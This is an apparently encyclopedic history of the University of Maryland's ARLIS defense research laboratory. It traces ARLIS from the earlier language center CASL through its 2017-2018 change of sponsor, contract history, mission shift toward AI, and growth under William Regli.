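# The founding of ARLIS, the University of Maryland's defense intelligence research laboratory

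## What a University Affiliated Research Center is, and Maryland's language center, 2003 to 2017

The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) is a research center at the University of Maryland that works for the US Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. ARLIS's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists fields including artificial intelligence, supply chains, quantum technology and how people work with machines. The laboratory dates its founding to 2018, when it replaced the Center for Advanced Study of Language (CASL) and came under a new Pentagon sponsor. CASL, also at Maryland, had done language research for the government since 2003.

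A University Affiliated Research Center, or UARC, is a research organization within a university that the Department of Defense designates to maintain an essential research capability over the long term. Few universities have one. CASL was a UARC, and ARLIS is one. UARC rules determined who could change the Maryland center's sponsor, what work the center could accept and how it was funded.

### The designation and its obligations

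The oldest UARCs grew out of Second World War research programs. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University dates from 1942, but the Pentagon made the category official only in 1996, according to the Department of Defense's undated page *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*. The Army or the Navy sponsors nine of the fifteen centers on that page. The page also lists ARLIS, but gives its founding year as 2017 instead of 2018.

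The Department of Defense's *Engagement Guide* (2013) gives the usual definition of a UARC. A UARC receives an average of more than $6 million a year in sole-source funds, which come from contracts the government awards without competition. It also establishes or maintains an essential engineering, research or development capability, has a long-term strategic relationship with the Department, and is formally designated as a UARC. The Department's earlier *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010) kept the original threshold of $2 million a year for centers that existed before fiscal year 2010, including CASL.

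Under the 2010 plan, a university laboratory can receive far more than $6 million a year without competition and still not be a UARC if it receives the awards under a different legal authority. The Department specifies in writing the fields of expertise it pays a UARC to maintain. These government-approved fields are the center's core competencies, and all of its UARC contract work must fall within them.

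The Director of Defense Research and Engineering had the power to designate UARCs in 2010, and an assistant secretary had it in 2013. According to the more recent page, only the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering can establish, transfer or terminate one. A defense office that wants a new UARC must normally choose the university through a competition. The 2010 plan allows two exceptions. The first is for a university that has worked for the Department for so long that no other has comparable capabilities. The second is for a university that already has a UARC whose sponsor cannot fit another defense office's needs within the existing competencies. In that case, the Pentagon may set up an additional center at the same university without competition. Neither exception appears on the more recent page, which describes only "a rigorous review and competitive selection process".

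In return for contracts awarded without competition, a UARC accepts limits on competing for other work. It may compete for science and technology work unless its contract forbids it, but it generally may not bid against companies for development or production work that draws on engineering expertise it built up or maintained through its sole-source contracts. Otherwise a company could have to bid against a rival whose expertise taxpayers had funded. The 2013 guide sets out this rule a few pages after overstating it as a "prohibition to compete with industry". The primary sponsor's contract fixes the exact limits, and a waiver needs approval from the Pentagon's research office. A UARC may also work for industry if it screens and documents each job. If it makes its capabilities available to one industrial partner, it must make them equally available to the others.

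Because UARC staff can have access to sensitive government data and companies' proprietary information, beyond what an ordinary contractor would see, each center must have a conflict-of-interest policy. The policy must cover organizational conflicts, which arise from the center's business relationships, and personal ones, which arise from the private interests of its employees, consultants and advisers. *Industry Day* (2022), a set of slides by Keith McBride and other speakers at an Air Force event for universities interested in UARC status, reproduces a clause from the contract of Penn State's UARC. Under that clause, the government may terminate the contract for default if the laboratory knows of a conflict and does not disclose it immediately and in full.

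About every five years, when the main contract comes up for renewal, the sponsor leads a comprehensive review. It considers whether the center's core competencies still matter to its mission, whether the work has stayed within them, how well the center has performed, whether its costs are reasonable and whether it has avoided conflicts of interest. For Penn State, the Navy also surveys the offices that have paid for most of the work. The Pentagon's research office gives final approval. A UARC whose specialty no longer fits its sponsor's mission therefore has a problem at renewal, even if it has performed well.

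UARC work differs from most academic research. At the same Air Force event, Erin Fitzgerald-Rey, who directed ARLIS's network of partner universities, said that UARC proposals start from the government's needs and are developed in coordination with government staff. Most projects last 12 to 18 months. Many restrict non-US citizens' participation and require a security review before publication.

### The law on awards without competition

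Federal agencies must normally open their contracts to competition. The law lists seven situations in which a defense agency may do otherwise, and UARCs depend on part of the third. An agency may choose a particular source when this is necessary "to establish or maintain an essential engineering, research, or development capability" at an educational or other nonprofit institution, or at a federally funded research and development center. (The last is a separate kind of body, such as the RAND Corporation's defense research divisions. Congress caps the staff of those centers each year.)

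The 2013 guide cites this rule as 10 U.S.C. 2304(c)(3)(B). Congress has since moved it without changing its substance, and the current citation, in the U.S. Code's *Use of procedures other than competitive procedures*, is 10 U.S.C. 3204(a)(3)(B), effective 1 January 2022. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Ordering Guide* (2026), which explains how to place work with another UARC, still uses a version of the old number. The guides also cite section 6.302-3 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, which puts the statute into practice. That citation also needs care because the government rewrote and renumbered this part of the rulebook in 2025, as a comparison of the two versions in Schwabe's *Part 6—Competition Requirements* (2025) shows.

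An agency that uses a legal exception must still justify the award in writing. The contracting officer, the official with authority to commit the government, writes a justification that identifies the exception, gives the reasons for using it, finds that the expected cost is fair and reasonable, describes any market survey, and lists other organizations that expressed written interest. A more senior official must then approve it, and larger contracts need higher approval. Congress raised the approval thresholds in 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *§3204 Use of Procedures Other Than Competitive Procedures* (2026), a copy of the statute with its amendments, the lowest level of approval now starts above $10 million, up from $500,000. Approval by the agency's most senior procurement official is required above $500 million, up from $75 million. The agency must normally publish the justification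 within 14 days of the award.

### Who orders the work, and how the money moves

A UARC project can involve up to three government offices. The primary sponsor is the defense office or agency that formally oversees the center. It maintains the definition of the core competencies, collects yearly figures on funding and staff, and leads the five-year review. The contracting activity is the defense component that awards the contract and ensures that the work fits the competencies. A center can have several contracting activities. The tasking activity is the office that wants the research and pays for it. It has to explain why the UARC is the best choice and then monitor performance and cost. In a hypothetical example in the 2013 guide, the Navy is the primary sponsor, Naval Sea Systems Command awards the contract, and an assessment branch called N81 orders the work.

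Other defense offices can also send work to the center. Under the 2010 plan, the sponsor may not reject this work without sufficient cause, but the center must ensure that it does not disrupt the sponsor's own work.

A University Affiliated Research Center usually works under an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract, which sets general terms and a maximum value, called the ceiling, and leaves the projects to be defined later. Each project is a task order with its own statement of work, schedule and funding. The total funding in those orders can be far below the ceiling.

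Suppose a sponsor arranges a five-year IDIQ contract with a university laboratory and sets a $50 million ceiling. Government offices can order up to that amount of work, but they don't have to. An Army office then wants a study of how analysts use translation software, so the contracting officer places a $2.1 million task order, made up of an estimated cost of $2 million and a fee of $100,000. The Army office has only part of the money this year, so the government initially obligates, or legally commits, $1.2 million. The same contract could be reported as $50 million, $2.1 million or $1.2 million, depending on whether one quotes the ceiling, the order's value or the obligated funds.

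The order in the example is cost-plus-fixed-fee, which is typical for UARCs. The government reimburses the allowable costs and adds a fee that the two sides agreed on beforehand, here $100,000. If the study costs $1.9 million, the government pays $2 million. If the costs reach $2.2 million and the government agrees to cover them, it pays $2.3 million. The fee stays the same, so the laboratory doesn't earn a larger one by spending more.

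Georgia Tech's contract for electronic warfare work with the Air Force has a ceiling of $1.53 billion over the ten years from July 2019. Each new task must fit within the core competencies and the remaining ceiling, and the contract excludes some work, such as production beyond the prototype stage. ARLIS uses the same kind of arrangement. Any authorized defense contracting officer can place a task order on its main contract, and agencies outside the Defense Department can seek their own sole-source contracts for work within its competencies. ARLIS reports awarded and obligated funding as separate figures, which are not interchangeable.

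### The Center for Advanced Study of Language

CASL began in March 2003. A recruiting notice from that November describes the center's mission as research to improve "performance on language tasks relevant to the work of government language professionals" (Price, 2003, *UofMaryland CASL Research Scientist Job*). The center focused mainly on less commonly taught languages, how government staff learn and maintain a foreign language (especially at advanced levels), the use of language skills across government jobs, and better language technology.

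According to another notice, Young (2003), *Job at CASL of UMD in Arabic Dialectology Research*, the Department of Defense had given Maryland a five-year contract to establish the center, and CASL expected to have nearly 100 researchers and support staff within a year. The advertised job, which gives an idea of the early work, involved collecting, transcribing and analyzing recorded speech in varieties of Arabic. Applicants needed US citizenship and had to be able to obtain a security clearance. Price was looking for more senior scientists, who would lead up to $5 million of research a year. Both notices describe hiring plans, and neither includes a total budget, so they indicate only the intended scale.

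Richard Brecht was the first executive director, according to the history published by Maryland's National Foreign Language Center (NFLC). Brecht had directed the NFLC from 1999 to 2003 and earlier chaired the university's department of Germanic and Slavic languages, according to a curriculum vitae from American Councils (2026), where Brecht later co-directed a research center.

The intelligence agencies were open about why they wanted such a center. At the opening of CASL's new building in October 2005, Porter Goss, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), admitted that in language "we start out a little behind the curve", the CIA reported. In a notice by March (2007), in *Jobs*, CASL described itself to applicants as the nation's tenth UARC.

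CASL's primary sponsor was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and so needs linguists. The Department of Defense's 2013 guide names the NSA as sponsor and lists both the university's executive director and a "Government Director at CASL". According to *Jobs* (Wallsten, 2012), an advertisement for the executive director's post, the executive director reported to the university's vice president for research but carried out a research agenda approved by the government.

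The NSA connection brought the center unsought publicity in June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed himself as the source of the leaks about the agency's surveillance. Snowden had once worked as a security guard at an NSA facility at the university, and Mother Jones (2013) tried to explain what CASL did in *What Happens in the University of Maryland NSA Facility Where Edward Snowden Worked?*

The official answer was in the list of core competencies that the Pentagon had published two months earlier. CASL had four:

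- Foreign languages and dialects, with national security interests deciding which experts to hire from a field of more than 6,700 languages.
- Linguistics, from phonology and syntax to computational linguistics.
- Disciplines related to analysis and critical thinking, such as cognitive science, psychology and philosophy.
- Disciplines related to the handling and sharing of information, among them artificial intelligence, machine learning, data mining and human-computer interaction.

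The fourth entry shows that artificial intelligence and machine learning were within the Maryland center's approved scope at least five years before ARLIS existed. The list does not show how much of that work CASL did, because a core competency is a field the center must maintain and may accept orders in, and the same entry includes organizational behavior. However, the center was hiring in computational linguistics in 2003, so computing was not a late addition.

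Much of the research concerned adults learning languages. The best-documented project had funding from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Receive DARPA Funding to Study Language Learning* announced up to $8.58 million for a study led by CASL with Maryland engineers and Arizona State University. The researchers wanted to know whether stimulating the vagus nerve with a low voltage through an earbud makes the adult brain more adaptable and helps people learn a second language. The announcement came with the award, before the study had findings, so it is evidence of CASL's ambitions and ability to attract money, but not of whether the method works.

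Some of the center's output was not meant for the public. CASL split its May 2012 research summit into a day for people with top-secret clearances and a public day, according to CASLS, a separate language center at the University of Oregon. The exhibit hall had more than 40 posters, demonstrations and presentations, and the program included forecasting through cultural and strategic analysis as well as language.

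That same month, Glenn Nordin, the Pentagon's principal foreign language adviser, described CASL to a Senate hearing as a critical defense program, according to the university's *UMD's Center for Advanced Study of Language Cited as a Critical DoD Program* (2012). His praise came from the department that funded the center, but it shows that CASL had support there in its tenth year.

Amy Weinberg, who had appointments in linguistics and computer science, succeeded Brecht. She had played a key part in founding CASL, ran its research area on technical use from 2004 to 2007, and returned in 2010 as deputy executive director, according to the University of Maryland's *Amy Weinberg takes position as deputy executive director at CASL* (2010). The university advertised the top post in July 2012, and by April 2013 Weinberg held it and was also directing the center's research.

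The university was searching again by May 2014. In its notice in LINGUIST List's *Jobs* (2014), it asked for at least ten years of senior leadership in academia, government or industry, but no longer required a degree in a field related to CASL's competencies, as it had two years earlier. It chose Michael May, who took over in January 2015, according to the university's announcement, *Center for Advanced Study of Language Appoints Michael May Executive Director* (2015). May had a doctorate in political science and 22 years at the FBI, most recently as its senior national intelligence officer for cyber. He was the first head of CASL whose career had been in intelligence rather than the study of language. Weinberg became deputy director and director of research again.

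## The change of sponsor, mission and leadership, 2017 to 2018

Michael May did not stay long at CASL. In June 2017 Steve Fetter became acting executive director, according to *Regli named interim executive director of ARLIS* (2018), an announcement from the Institute for Systems Research, one of Maryland's engineering institutes. Fetter was a physicist by training and a former dean of the School of Public Policy who had worked in the White House science office, the State Department and the Pentagon. He was also an associate provost, and he took over the Graduate School while in charge of CASL, according to provost Mary Ann Rankin's letter to colleagues, *New Dean of the Graduate School*. CASL therefore went through the biggest change in its history under an administrator who had other jobs. Neither the letter nor the announcement gives a reason for May's departure.

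### The contract of December 2017

The earliest dated evidence of a new sponsor is contract HQ0034-18-D-0005, which Washington Headquarters Services (WHS), a Pentagon support agency, awarded to the University of Maryland. HigherGov's *HQ003418D0005*, a commercial copy of the federal record, gives the start date as 18 December 2017. (Federal Compass' *HQ003418D0005*, from a similar service, gives 19 December as the award date.) The contract was funded by the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, or OUSD(I), which supervises military intelligence for the Secretary of Defense. The record still gave the project name as "CASL" when it was last modified, in October 2025.

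WHS received one offer and held no competition. The recorded reason is "Mobilization, Essential R&D", shorthand for the legal exception UARCs depend on. HigherGov's summary also includes the phrase "full & open", but that looks like an error, since the detailed entries all point to a sole-source award.

The contract was a cost-plus-fixed-fee IDIQ with a one-year base period and an ordering period that eventually ran to 30 December 2022. Its original ceiling is uncertain. HigherGov gives $142 million as the starting figure, but Washington Headquarters Services' *NOTICE OF INTENT* (2021) announced a plan to raise the ceiling from $92 million to $142 million. The 2017 ceiling was therefore at most $92 million, unless the agency had since lowered it.

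Under the UARC rules, OUSD(I) was now the primary sponsor and WHS the contracting activity. The tasking activity, the office paying for the research, varied from order to order. Federal Compass names the Under Secretary's office as the buyer, which conflates the sponsor's role with that of WHS.

Federal Compass lists six task orders from the contract's first nine months. The first characters of an order number identify the contracting office that placed it.

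| Date | Order number | Placed by | Funds obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2017 | HQ003418F0030 | WHS | $555,500 |
| 4 May 2018 | HR001118F0020 | DARPA | $125,600 |
| 29 August 2018 | FA701418F1025 | Air Force | $85,700 |
| 29 August 2018 | FA701418F1027 | Air Force | $141,500 |
| 27 September 2018 | W91WFU18F0106 | Army | $225,300 |
| 28 September 2018 | HDTRA318F0007 | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | $272,200 |

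The six orders total about $1.4 million. DARPA was presumably the tasking activity for the May order, which its own contracting office placed on the contract WHS had already awarded. OUSD(I) was still the sponsor. WHS probably placed the December order for OUSD(I), but Federal Compass does not identify the customer.

Orders came slowly. More than four months passed between the December order and DARPA's, and just over half the money came in the last five weeks of the federal fiscal year, which ends on 30 September. Some of that money may have come even later, because the list gives total obligations for each order and an office can add funds after placing one. ARLIS's *Inaugural Report 2020* (2020) puts revenue for fiscal year 2018 at $2 million. Revenue and obligations measure different things, but both figures are far smaller than the award CASL had won from DARPA for a single study.

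### The change of sponsor

The university dates the transfer to 2018 but gives no day or month. OUSD(I) was already funding the main contract in December 2017, so the Pentagon may have completed the formal transfer after the contract began. The Department of Defense gives 2017 as ARLIS's founding year in its list of UARCs, possibly because it counts from the contract.

No published account explains why the National Security Agency gave up its sponsorship. The university's announcement and ARLIS's first report both mention a transition but give no reason for it. The timing suggests a possible link to the sponsor's review of the center, which would have been due in early 2018, at the end of a third five-year term counted from CASL's first contract. The NSA may have decided that it no longer needed to sponsor a language center, or OUSD(I) may have wanted a research center and asked for this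 one, but the public evidence doesn't favor either explanation. The NSA did not cut its ties, since ARLIS lists it among the laboratory's funders in fiscal year 2020.

The new sponsor was then called the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. According to the U.S. Code's *Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security*, Congress added "and Security" to the title on 20 December 2019, two years after the contract began. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites the same provision, section 1621 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. The act treats references to the old title in existing federal records as references to the new one. ARLIS and Federal Compass both use the longer title, OUSD(I&S), when they describe events of 2017 and 2018.

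The laboratory thus had "Security" in its name at least a year before its sponsor did, but the office was already responsible for security before its name changed. In August 2018 Congress rewrote the under secretary's duties, which the statute had previously left to the Secretary of Defense to define. The new list includes personnel security, industrial security and the protection of classified information.

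It is also unclear when the center took its new name. The university was using "ARLIS" by 17 December 2018. Rankin's letter, which is undated but probably from that spring, still refers to the Center for Advanced Study of Language. If the letter does date from then, the new name most likely came into use between spring and mid-December 2018.

### The staff

CASL laid off dozens of research faculty, with advance notice, during the transitions of 2017 and 2018, according to court documents described by The Diamondback (2025), the university's student newspaper. In 2018 its leaders also decided that budget cuts required a smaller support staff, and they dismissed four people. The center had 165 employees at the time. Their wages would have come to far more than $2 million a year, so the center must have relied mostly on older contracts or university money.

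These details are public because two of the four sued. Both were Black men who worked in information technology, and both alleged that the university had discriminated against them. Six of the 165 employees were Black, and three of those six were among the four who lost their jobs. According to the suits, managers called the three to a separate building and dismissed them in front of an armed plainclothes police officer, while the fourth, an Asian employee, was told about a week later in the director's office, without police present. University officials testified that the three had access to highly sensitive information and that staff with such access may not work after receiving notice. They said the officer was in the room because of concern about how one of the men might react.

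Judges dismissed the claims of a hostile work environment but let the claims about the layoffs go forward. In October 2025 a state board approved a $500,000 settlement, most of it for legal fees. The university admitted no liability, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the layoffs were discriminatory. The Diamondback does not report how many of the laid-off researchers had worked on language, or how many of CASL's staff stayed on at ARLIS.

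### The new mission and William Regli

The university announced the new mission on 17 December 2018, a year after the contract began. ARLIS would focus on "human-machine and social systems, autonomy and artificial intelligence", along with other advanced technologies that the defense and intelligence agencies needed. This description does not mention language, although CASL's purpose in 2003 had been to help government language professionals work better.

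Artificial intelligence, which had been one item in the last of CASL's four competencies, was now in the mission statement. Language became less prominent, and by 2020 ARLIS placed "Language and Culture as Research Enablers" last among its six mission areas, after such subjects as disinformation, supply chains and the risk from an organization's own insiders. Linguists still had work, but much of it supported other people's projects, for instance analyzing social media posts in Russian or Polish.

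The same announcement named William Regli, a computer scientist who directed the Institute for Systems Research, as interim executive director. Darryll Pines, the dean of engineering, had chosen him. Fetter returned to the Graduate School. CASL's executive director had reported to the vice president for research, so an appointment by the dean of engineering suggests that the center was moving closer to the engineering school, although the announcement does not specify a reporting line.

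Regli had a doctorate from Maryland and had recently spent three years at DARPA. He was deputy director of its Defense Sciences Office from September 2014 and acting director from January to July 2017. He then worked as special assistant to the agency's director until December 2017, according to *William Regli*, a biography from the computing research association CRA. ARLIS reports that while he was there, the Defense Sciences Office started programs in artificial intelligence, social science and other fields. The new mission combined artificial intelligence and social science. Regli's institute had also already worked with the center, as a partner in CASL's DARPA-funded study of nerve stimulation and language learning, according to the University of Maryland.

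Pines's two main reasons for the choice were that Regli would help ARLIS "build relationships with government customers" and create links with researchers on campus. The new contract had brought in six small orders over the previous year, so the laboratory most needed customers, and Regli had just come from an agency that was already one. Pines also expected the appointment to help the institute and the engineering school grow, and to make Maryland a major resource for the government in autonomy, artificial intelligence and research on human and social systems.

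The university had praised May in different terms in 2015, when Patrick O'Shea, then vice president for research, commended May's understanding of "the importance of language and language science" to national security, according to the University of Maryland.

The word "interim" later dropped out of Regli's title. He signed the 2020 report as executive director, and his ARLIS biography gives him that title for the whole period from 2018 to 2023. The Potomac Institute's *William Regli, PhD* calls him the "founding Executive Director". None of these accounts gives a date for the permanent appointment.

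Regli can fairly be called "founding" if the word means the first person the university picked to lead ARLIS under its new mission, and he oversaw most of the work of building the laboratory. But Fetter was in charge when the contract began, when the sponsor changed and, probably, when the center took its new name. He was acting head of ARLIS before Regli became interim head, and by 2020 he was on its board of external advisers.

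### A new institution, or CASL under another name

ARLIS's own publications support both readings. Its *Inaugural Report 2020* gives 2018 as the year the laboratory "was established" and counts revenue from its "inception" that year. ARLIS's *About* page also refers to "its establishment in 2018". But Regli opened the 2020 report by describing a transition for an existing UARC, and a later page traces "ARLIS's origins as a UARC" to the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when it was known as CASL.

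There is a good case for calling ARLIS a new organization. Within about 18 months, CASL's sponsor, main contract, name, mission and director all changed, and it lost dozens of researchers.

The UARC designation, however, passed from CASL to ARLIS. In its announcement, the university described a single UARC, formerly CASL, that moved to a new sponsor. A new UARC would normally have required a competition, but the 2017 contract records show only a sole-source award to Maryland. Some research also carried over. In 2020 ARLIS was still working on nerve stimulation and listed 19 languages, from Arabic to Urdu, for which its researchers had produced data.

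The contract notices are the best evidence of continuity. In August 2022, a Pentagon announcement reproduced by HigherGov still listed the same four core competencies for the center that CASL had in 2013. In a notice from the same month, *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS)* (2022), Washington Headquarters Services credited ARLIS with "significant contributions" to the intelligence agencies' language efforts, and most of the research topics it listed concerned language or the work of analysts.

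ARLIS's own 2020 report lists very different core competencies: social and behavioral sciences, data science, artificial intelligence and machine learning, engineering, and advanced computing. Contracting offices reuse old wording, so the Pentagon may have approved a new list before updating its notices. If it had not, ARLIS's early work on artificial intelligence had to fit within competencies written for CASL, most naturally the one on handling information. Applied artificial intelligence and autonomy did not appear among the main fields in the contract announcements until February 2023, more than four years after the university announced them as the laboratory's mission.

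## Growth under the first contract, 2019 to 2023

Orders increased sharply in January 2019. On 7 January an Army contracting office placed an order that eventually reached $2.8 million, twice the total of the six orders from the contract's first nine months. DARPA placed an $817,400 order the same day and a $2.1 million order in February. Regli had been interim director for only three weeks when the first two arrived, so most of the negotiation probably took place before the university appointed him.

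Federal Compass lists 14 orders between 7 January and 6 June 2019, with obligations of about $9.4 million. DARPA placed five of them, worth $4 million, and WHS placed seven smaller ones, worth $2.4 million. As with the 2018 orders, some of that money may have come later.

New awards reached $46 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2021, when ARLIS had more than 60 projects, according to its *Annual Report 2021* (2021). Spending rose 36% in 2022. By then ARLIS accounted for more than 7% of the university's research spending, up from 0.58% five years earlier, according to its *2022 Annual Report* (2023). The growth may not have been steady. According to the 2021 report, awards rose every year, but according to the 2022 report, they leveled off during the pandemic and then soared. Annual research spending stayed below about $60 million through 2024, judging by the scale of a chart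 in ARLIS's annual report (2024).

Most of ARLIS's money came from offices other than its primary sponsor, the Under Secretary's office, OUSD(I&S). DARPA, Regli's former agency, became the largest customer, supplying 44% of the laboratory's funding in 2021 and 40% in 2022. Pines had hired Regli partly to build relationships with government customers. OUSD(I&S) presumably falls under "Other DOD" in the laboratory's breakdown, and that whole category's share fell from 37% in 2021 to 20% in 2022. The intelligence agencies' share rose from 3% but was still only 7% in 2022, although the breakdown may count some defense intelligence agencies elsewhere.

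### What the customers bought

Much of DARPA's funding for ARLIS went to testing or supporting other people's research. In September 2019 the agency ordered experiments on moving two of its computer hardware programs, HIVE and Software Defined Hardware, into practical use. According to HigherGov's *HQ003418D0005-HR001119F0096*, the order grew from $2.35 million to $4.4 million and ran for three years instead of one. About $890,000 came from pandemic emergency funds.

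DARPA's April 2022 order was for general "research program support services" and was worth up to $4.1 million over 20 months. HigherGov's *HQ003418D0005-HR001122F0024* estimates that the order paid for about 13 full-time staff. DARPA had obligated $3.7 million by the time the order ended in December 2023.

For another DARPA program, on designing secure computer chips, ARLIS built a shared cloud system in about three months. The system was meant to let competing companies work on the same designs without exposing their trade secrets. ARLIS reported that 14 companies and more than 125 people were using it by the end of 2022.

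The Navy was a growing customer. In March 2022 its undersea warfare center in Newport, Rhode Island, placed a $3 million order for an "uncompromisable information system", according to HigherGov's *HQ003418D0005-N6660422F0225*. ARLIS also tested software for Project Maven, the Pentagon's program to speed up its use of artificial intelligence. The software picked out names and events in the text of material that troops had collected during operations. ARLIS had not developed the software, and the government wanted an evaluator with no product to sell.

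### The opening of December 2021

On 2 December 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks, Under Secretary Ronald Moultrie and Darryll Pines, by then the university's president, cut a ribbon at the laboratory. The pandemic had delayed the ceremony. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence, Security Launches at University of Maryland* (2021), the three "officially launched" ARLIS. The university had announced the laboratory's mission three years earlier. The University of Maryland's *UMD, Defense Department Celebrate Opening of Intelligence and Security Center* (2021) describes the event more modestly, as the opening of the laboratory's facilities. The facilities had 128,000 square feet of secure space, with room for war games and for classified meetings of up to 180 people.

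Hicks called ARLIS the only UARC "focused on the intelligence and security communities". She listed threats from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and said the laboratory would help protect American technology, infrastructure and people. She also stressed that people, more than technology, are the front line in intelligence work. Moultrie, who ran the sponsoring office, said the field needed "both advanced technology and advanced human understanding", and that ARLIS was already helping his office get new technologies to users faster. Pines spoke about training students for intelligence careers.

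None of the three mentions foreign languages in the remarks that the Pentagon and the university quoted. The university's article does include language and culture among the laboratory's fields, and the Pentagon's lists research on human systems, artificial intelligence and advanced computing.

### The ceiling and the official description of the work

As orders accumulated, WHS had to raise the contract's ceiling repeatedly. The original ceiling was probably $92 million, the limit in place before an increase planned in 2021, because ARLIS describes the $500 million ceiling on its next contract as more than five times the first. WHS raised the ceiling from $142 million to $177 million in August 2022, and to $257 million in February 2023.

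Neither notice gives a reason, but the February increase may have been made to accommodate the orders on the contract. According to HigherGov, these had a combined potential value of $196.2 million, more than the August ceiling allowed. The government obligated $176 million in all, about 68% of the final ceiling and slightly less than the limit before the February increase.

The February notice, which Defense Daily reproduced, also states that the government was obligating $80 million at the time of the award. This is probably a mistake, because it would mean that the government obligated almost half of all the money under the contract in one day, in exactly the amount of the ceiling increase. The August notice, in Defense Daily, had stated that the increase obligated no funds.

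The descriptions of the work changed much more than the contract ceiling did. In August 2022 the Pentagon was paying for a center for research in "Language, Information, Culture, Cognition, and Behavior", with CASL's four core competencies. Six months later the notice no longer mentioned language and described a staff trained in cultural and social systems, applied artificial intelligence, autonomy, advanced computing and emerging technologies.

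ARLIS was working on these subjects before 2023. DARPA had been ordering hardware experiments since 2019 and had also placed an order for its quantum computing program, as HigherGov's *HQ003418D0005-HR001122F0068* shows. ARLIS was testing artificial intelligence for Project Maven by 2021. The Pentagon's article on the opening listed artificial intelligence and advanced computing among the laboratory's fields more than eight months before the August notices. Those notices probably kept the old wording because contracting offices often reuse text. In its August justification, WHS promised independent evaluation and guidance on language, culture and cognition. The February notice also reuses text, repeating most of that sentence with the new subjects in place of the old.

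Quantum computing fits less easily than artificial intelligence within CASL's listed competencies. Contracting officers either interpreted the list broadly or knew of a newer one that had not yet appeared in the notices.

ARLIS's 2022 report, published a month after the second increase, lists three core competencies: human and social systems, advanced computing and emerging technology, and intelligent human-machine systems. CASL's four competencies reappear, with a few additions, as fields of expertise within the first. Language therefore remained part of the laboratory's formal scope but had a smaller place in it.

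Language research also continued, including CASL's DARPA-funded study of nerve stimulation, which ended in August 2022. In double-blind experiments, stimulation before and during study improved people's ability to tell Mandarin tones apart and to learn words that differ only in tone. Stimulation during the test could make recall worse. In a field study with an Air Force training group in California, stimulation at the neck improved vocabulary learning. ARLIS concluded that the method can speed up language learning, but its summary gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell whether the gains would matter in a real course.

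### Interns and partner universities

In 2020 ARLIS started two programs to widen the pool of people available for this work. The first, Research for Intelligence & Security Challenges (RISC), is a ten-week summer internship for undergraduate and graduate students. Government offices supply real problems and realistic data, and the interns work on them in teams of two to four, with a faculty mentor and a government expert. Project topics in 2021 included declassification, permafrost mapping and the vulnerability of water systems to attack.

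The first summer was small and concentrated on artificial intelligence. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images, was the only sponsor, and ARLIS chose 17 interns from 27 applicants. The next year two more offices paid for projects, and ARLIS took 38 of 105 applicants. There were 103 interns in 2022. The primary sponsor funded the 2023 program through a $3.4 million order, according to HigherGov's *HQ003418D0005-HQ003423F0182*. (WHS placed that order in June 2023, so it must have extended the contract's ordering period beyond the December 2022 date in the federal record.)

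ARLIS reported that 689 students from more than 100 universities applied in 2025, and that 88 got places, in 35 teams. The program was much more selective than in 2020, when it accepted almost two-thirds of applicants, but smaller than in 2022.

RISC also helps students get through the security clearance process, which can keep graduates out of intelligence jobs. By November 2022, 91 of that summer's 103 interns had received a favorable decision. Of the 38 interns from 2021, 14 were working for the government, the defense industry or ARLIS by October 2022. ARLIS calls this "a clear return on investment", which seems premature. Some of the other interns were presumably still studying. Students who apply for an intelligence internship are also more likely than most to take such jobs anyway, so comparing the interns with rejected applicants would be more informative.

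The second program is a consortium, the Intelligence and Security University Research Enterprise (INSURE), which gives government offices access to researchers at other universities through ARLIS. A member can approach a government office with an idea, members can develop a proposal together, or an office can ask for expertise that ARLIS lacks. Someone at ARLIS oversees each project. Members can also use ARLIS's computer systems for controlled unclassified information, sensitive material that many universities are not equipped to handle. In one project, Morgan State University, a historically Black university in Baltimore, worked with ARLIS on security weaknesses in internet-connected devices.

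INSURE had 15 member universities in 13 states by the end of 2022. Four were historically Black or other minority-serving institutions, and eight had secure facilities and researchers with clearances. Two Australian universities had joined as affiliates. The consortium still had 15 members in 2024, when ARLIS began offering seed funding for joint projects with current and prospective members. ARLIS chose three projects for 2025, at Wisconsin, Arizona State and Washington University in St. Louis, all involving artificial intelligence. ARLIS says the consortium had taken part in more than $37 million of contracted research by 2025, but doesn't specify the period or how much of the money went to the other universities.

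ARLIS also ran INFER, a public forecasting program that combined many people's predictions about technology and world events for use by policymakers. INFER began in January 2022 and absorbed Foretell, an earlier project at Georgetown University, as ARLIS's chief scientist announced in Russell (2022), *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*. ARLIS ran INFER with the company Cultivate Labs and seed money from the foundation Open Philanthropy until the program moved to RAND, where it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024).

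### Regli's departure

Regli stepped down in 2023 after five years. In a joint letter dated 10 August, Pines and Gregory Ball, the vice president for research, credited Regli with increasing staff by 300% and raising contract awards "from $3.5 million in 2018 to $188 million over the life of ARLIS", according to ARLIS. The text ARLIS quoted does not include a reason for the departure.

The second achievement is based on comparing one year with a running total. A fairer comparison is between the 2018 figure and the $46 million of new awards in fiscal year 2021. That is about 13 times as much, which is still large growth for three years.

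The staff figure means that the workforce roughly quadrupled. ARLIS had more than 200 employees in 2024, which it said was 10% more than the year before. It therefore had perhaps 180 at the end of Regli's tenure and about 45 at the start. CASL had 165 in 2018, before its last layoffs. The counts may treat part-time staff and students differently, but they suggest that the center had lost most of its people by the end of 2018 and that much of the later hiring restored its former size. The new employees had different backgrounds. Those who joined in 2021 included seven engineers and a former counterintelligence director from the Pentagon's security agency.

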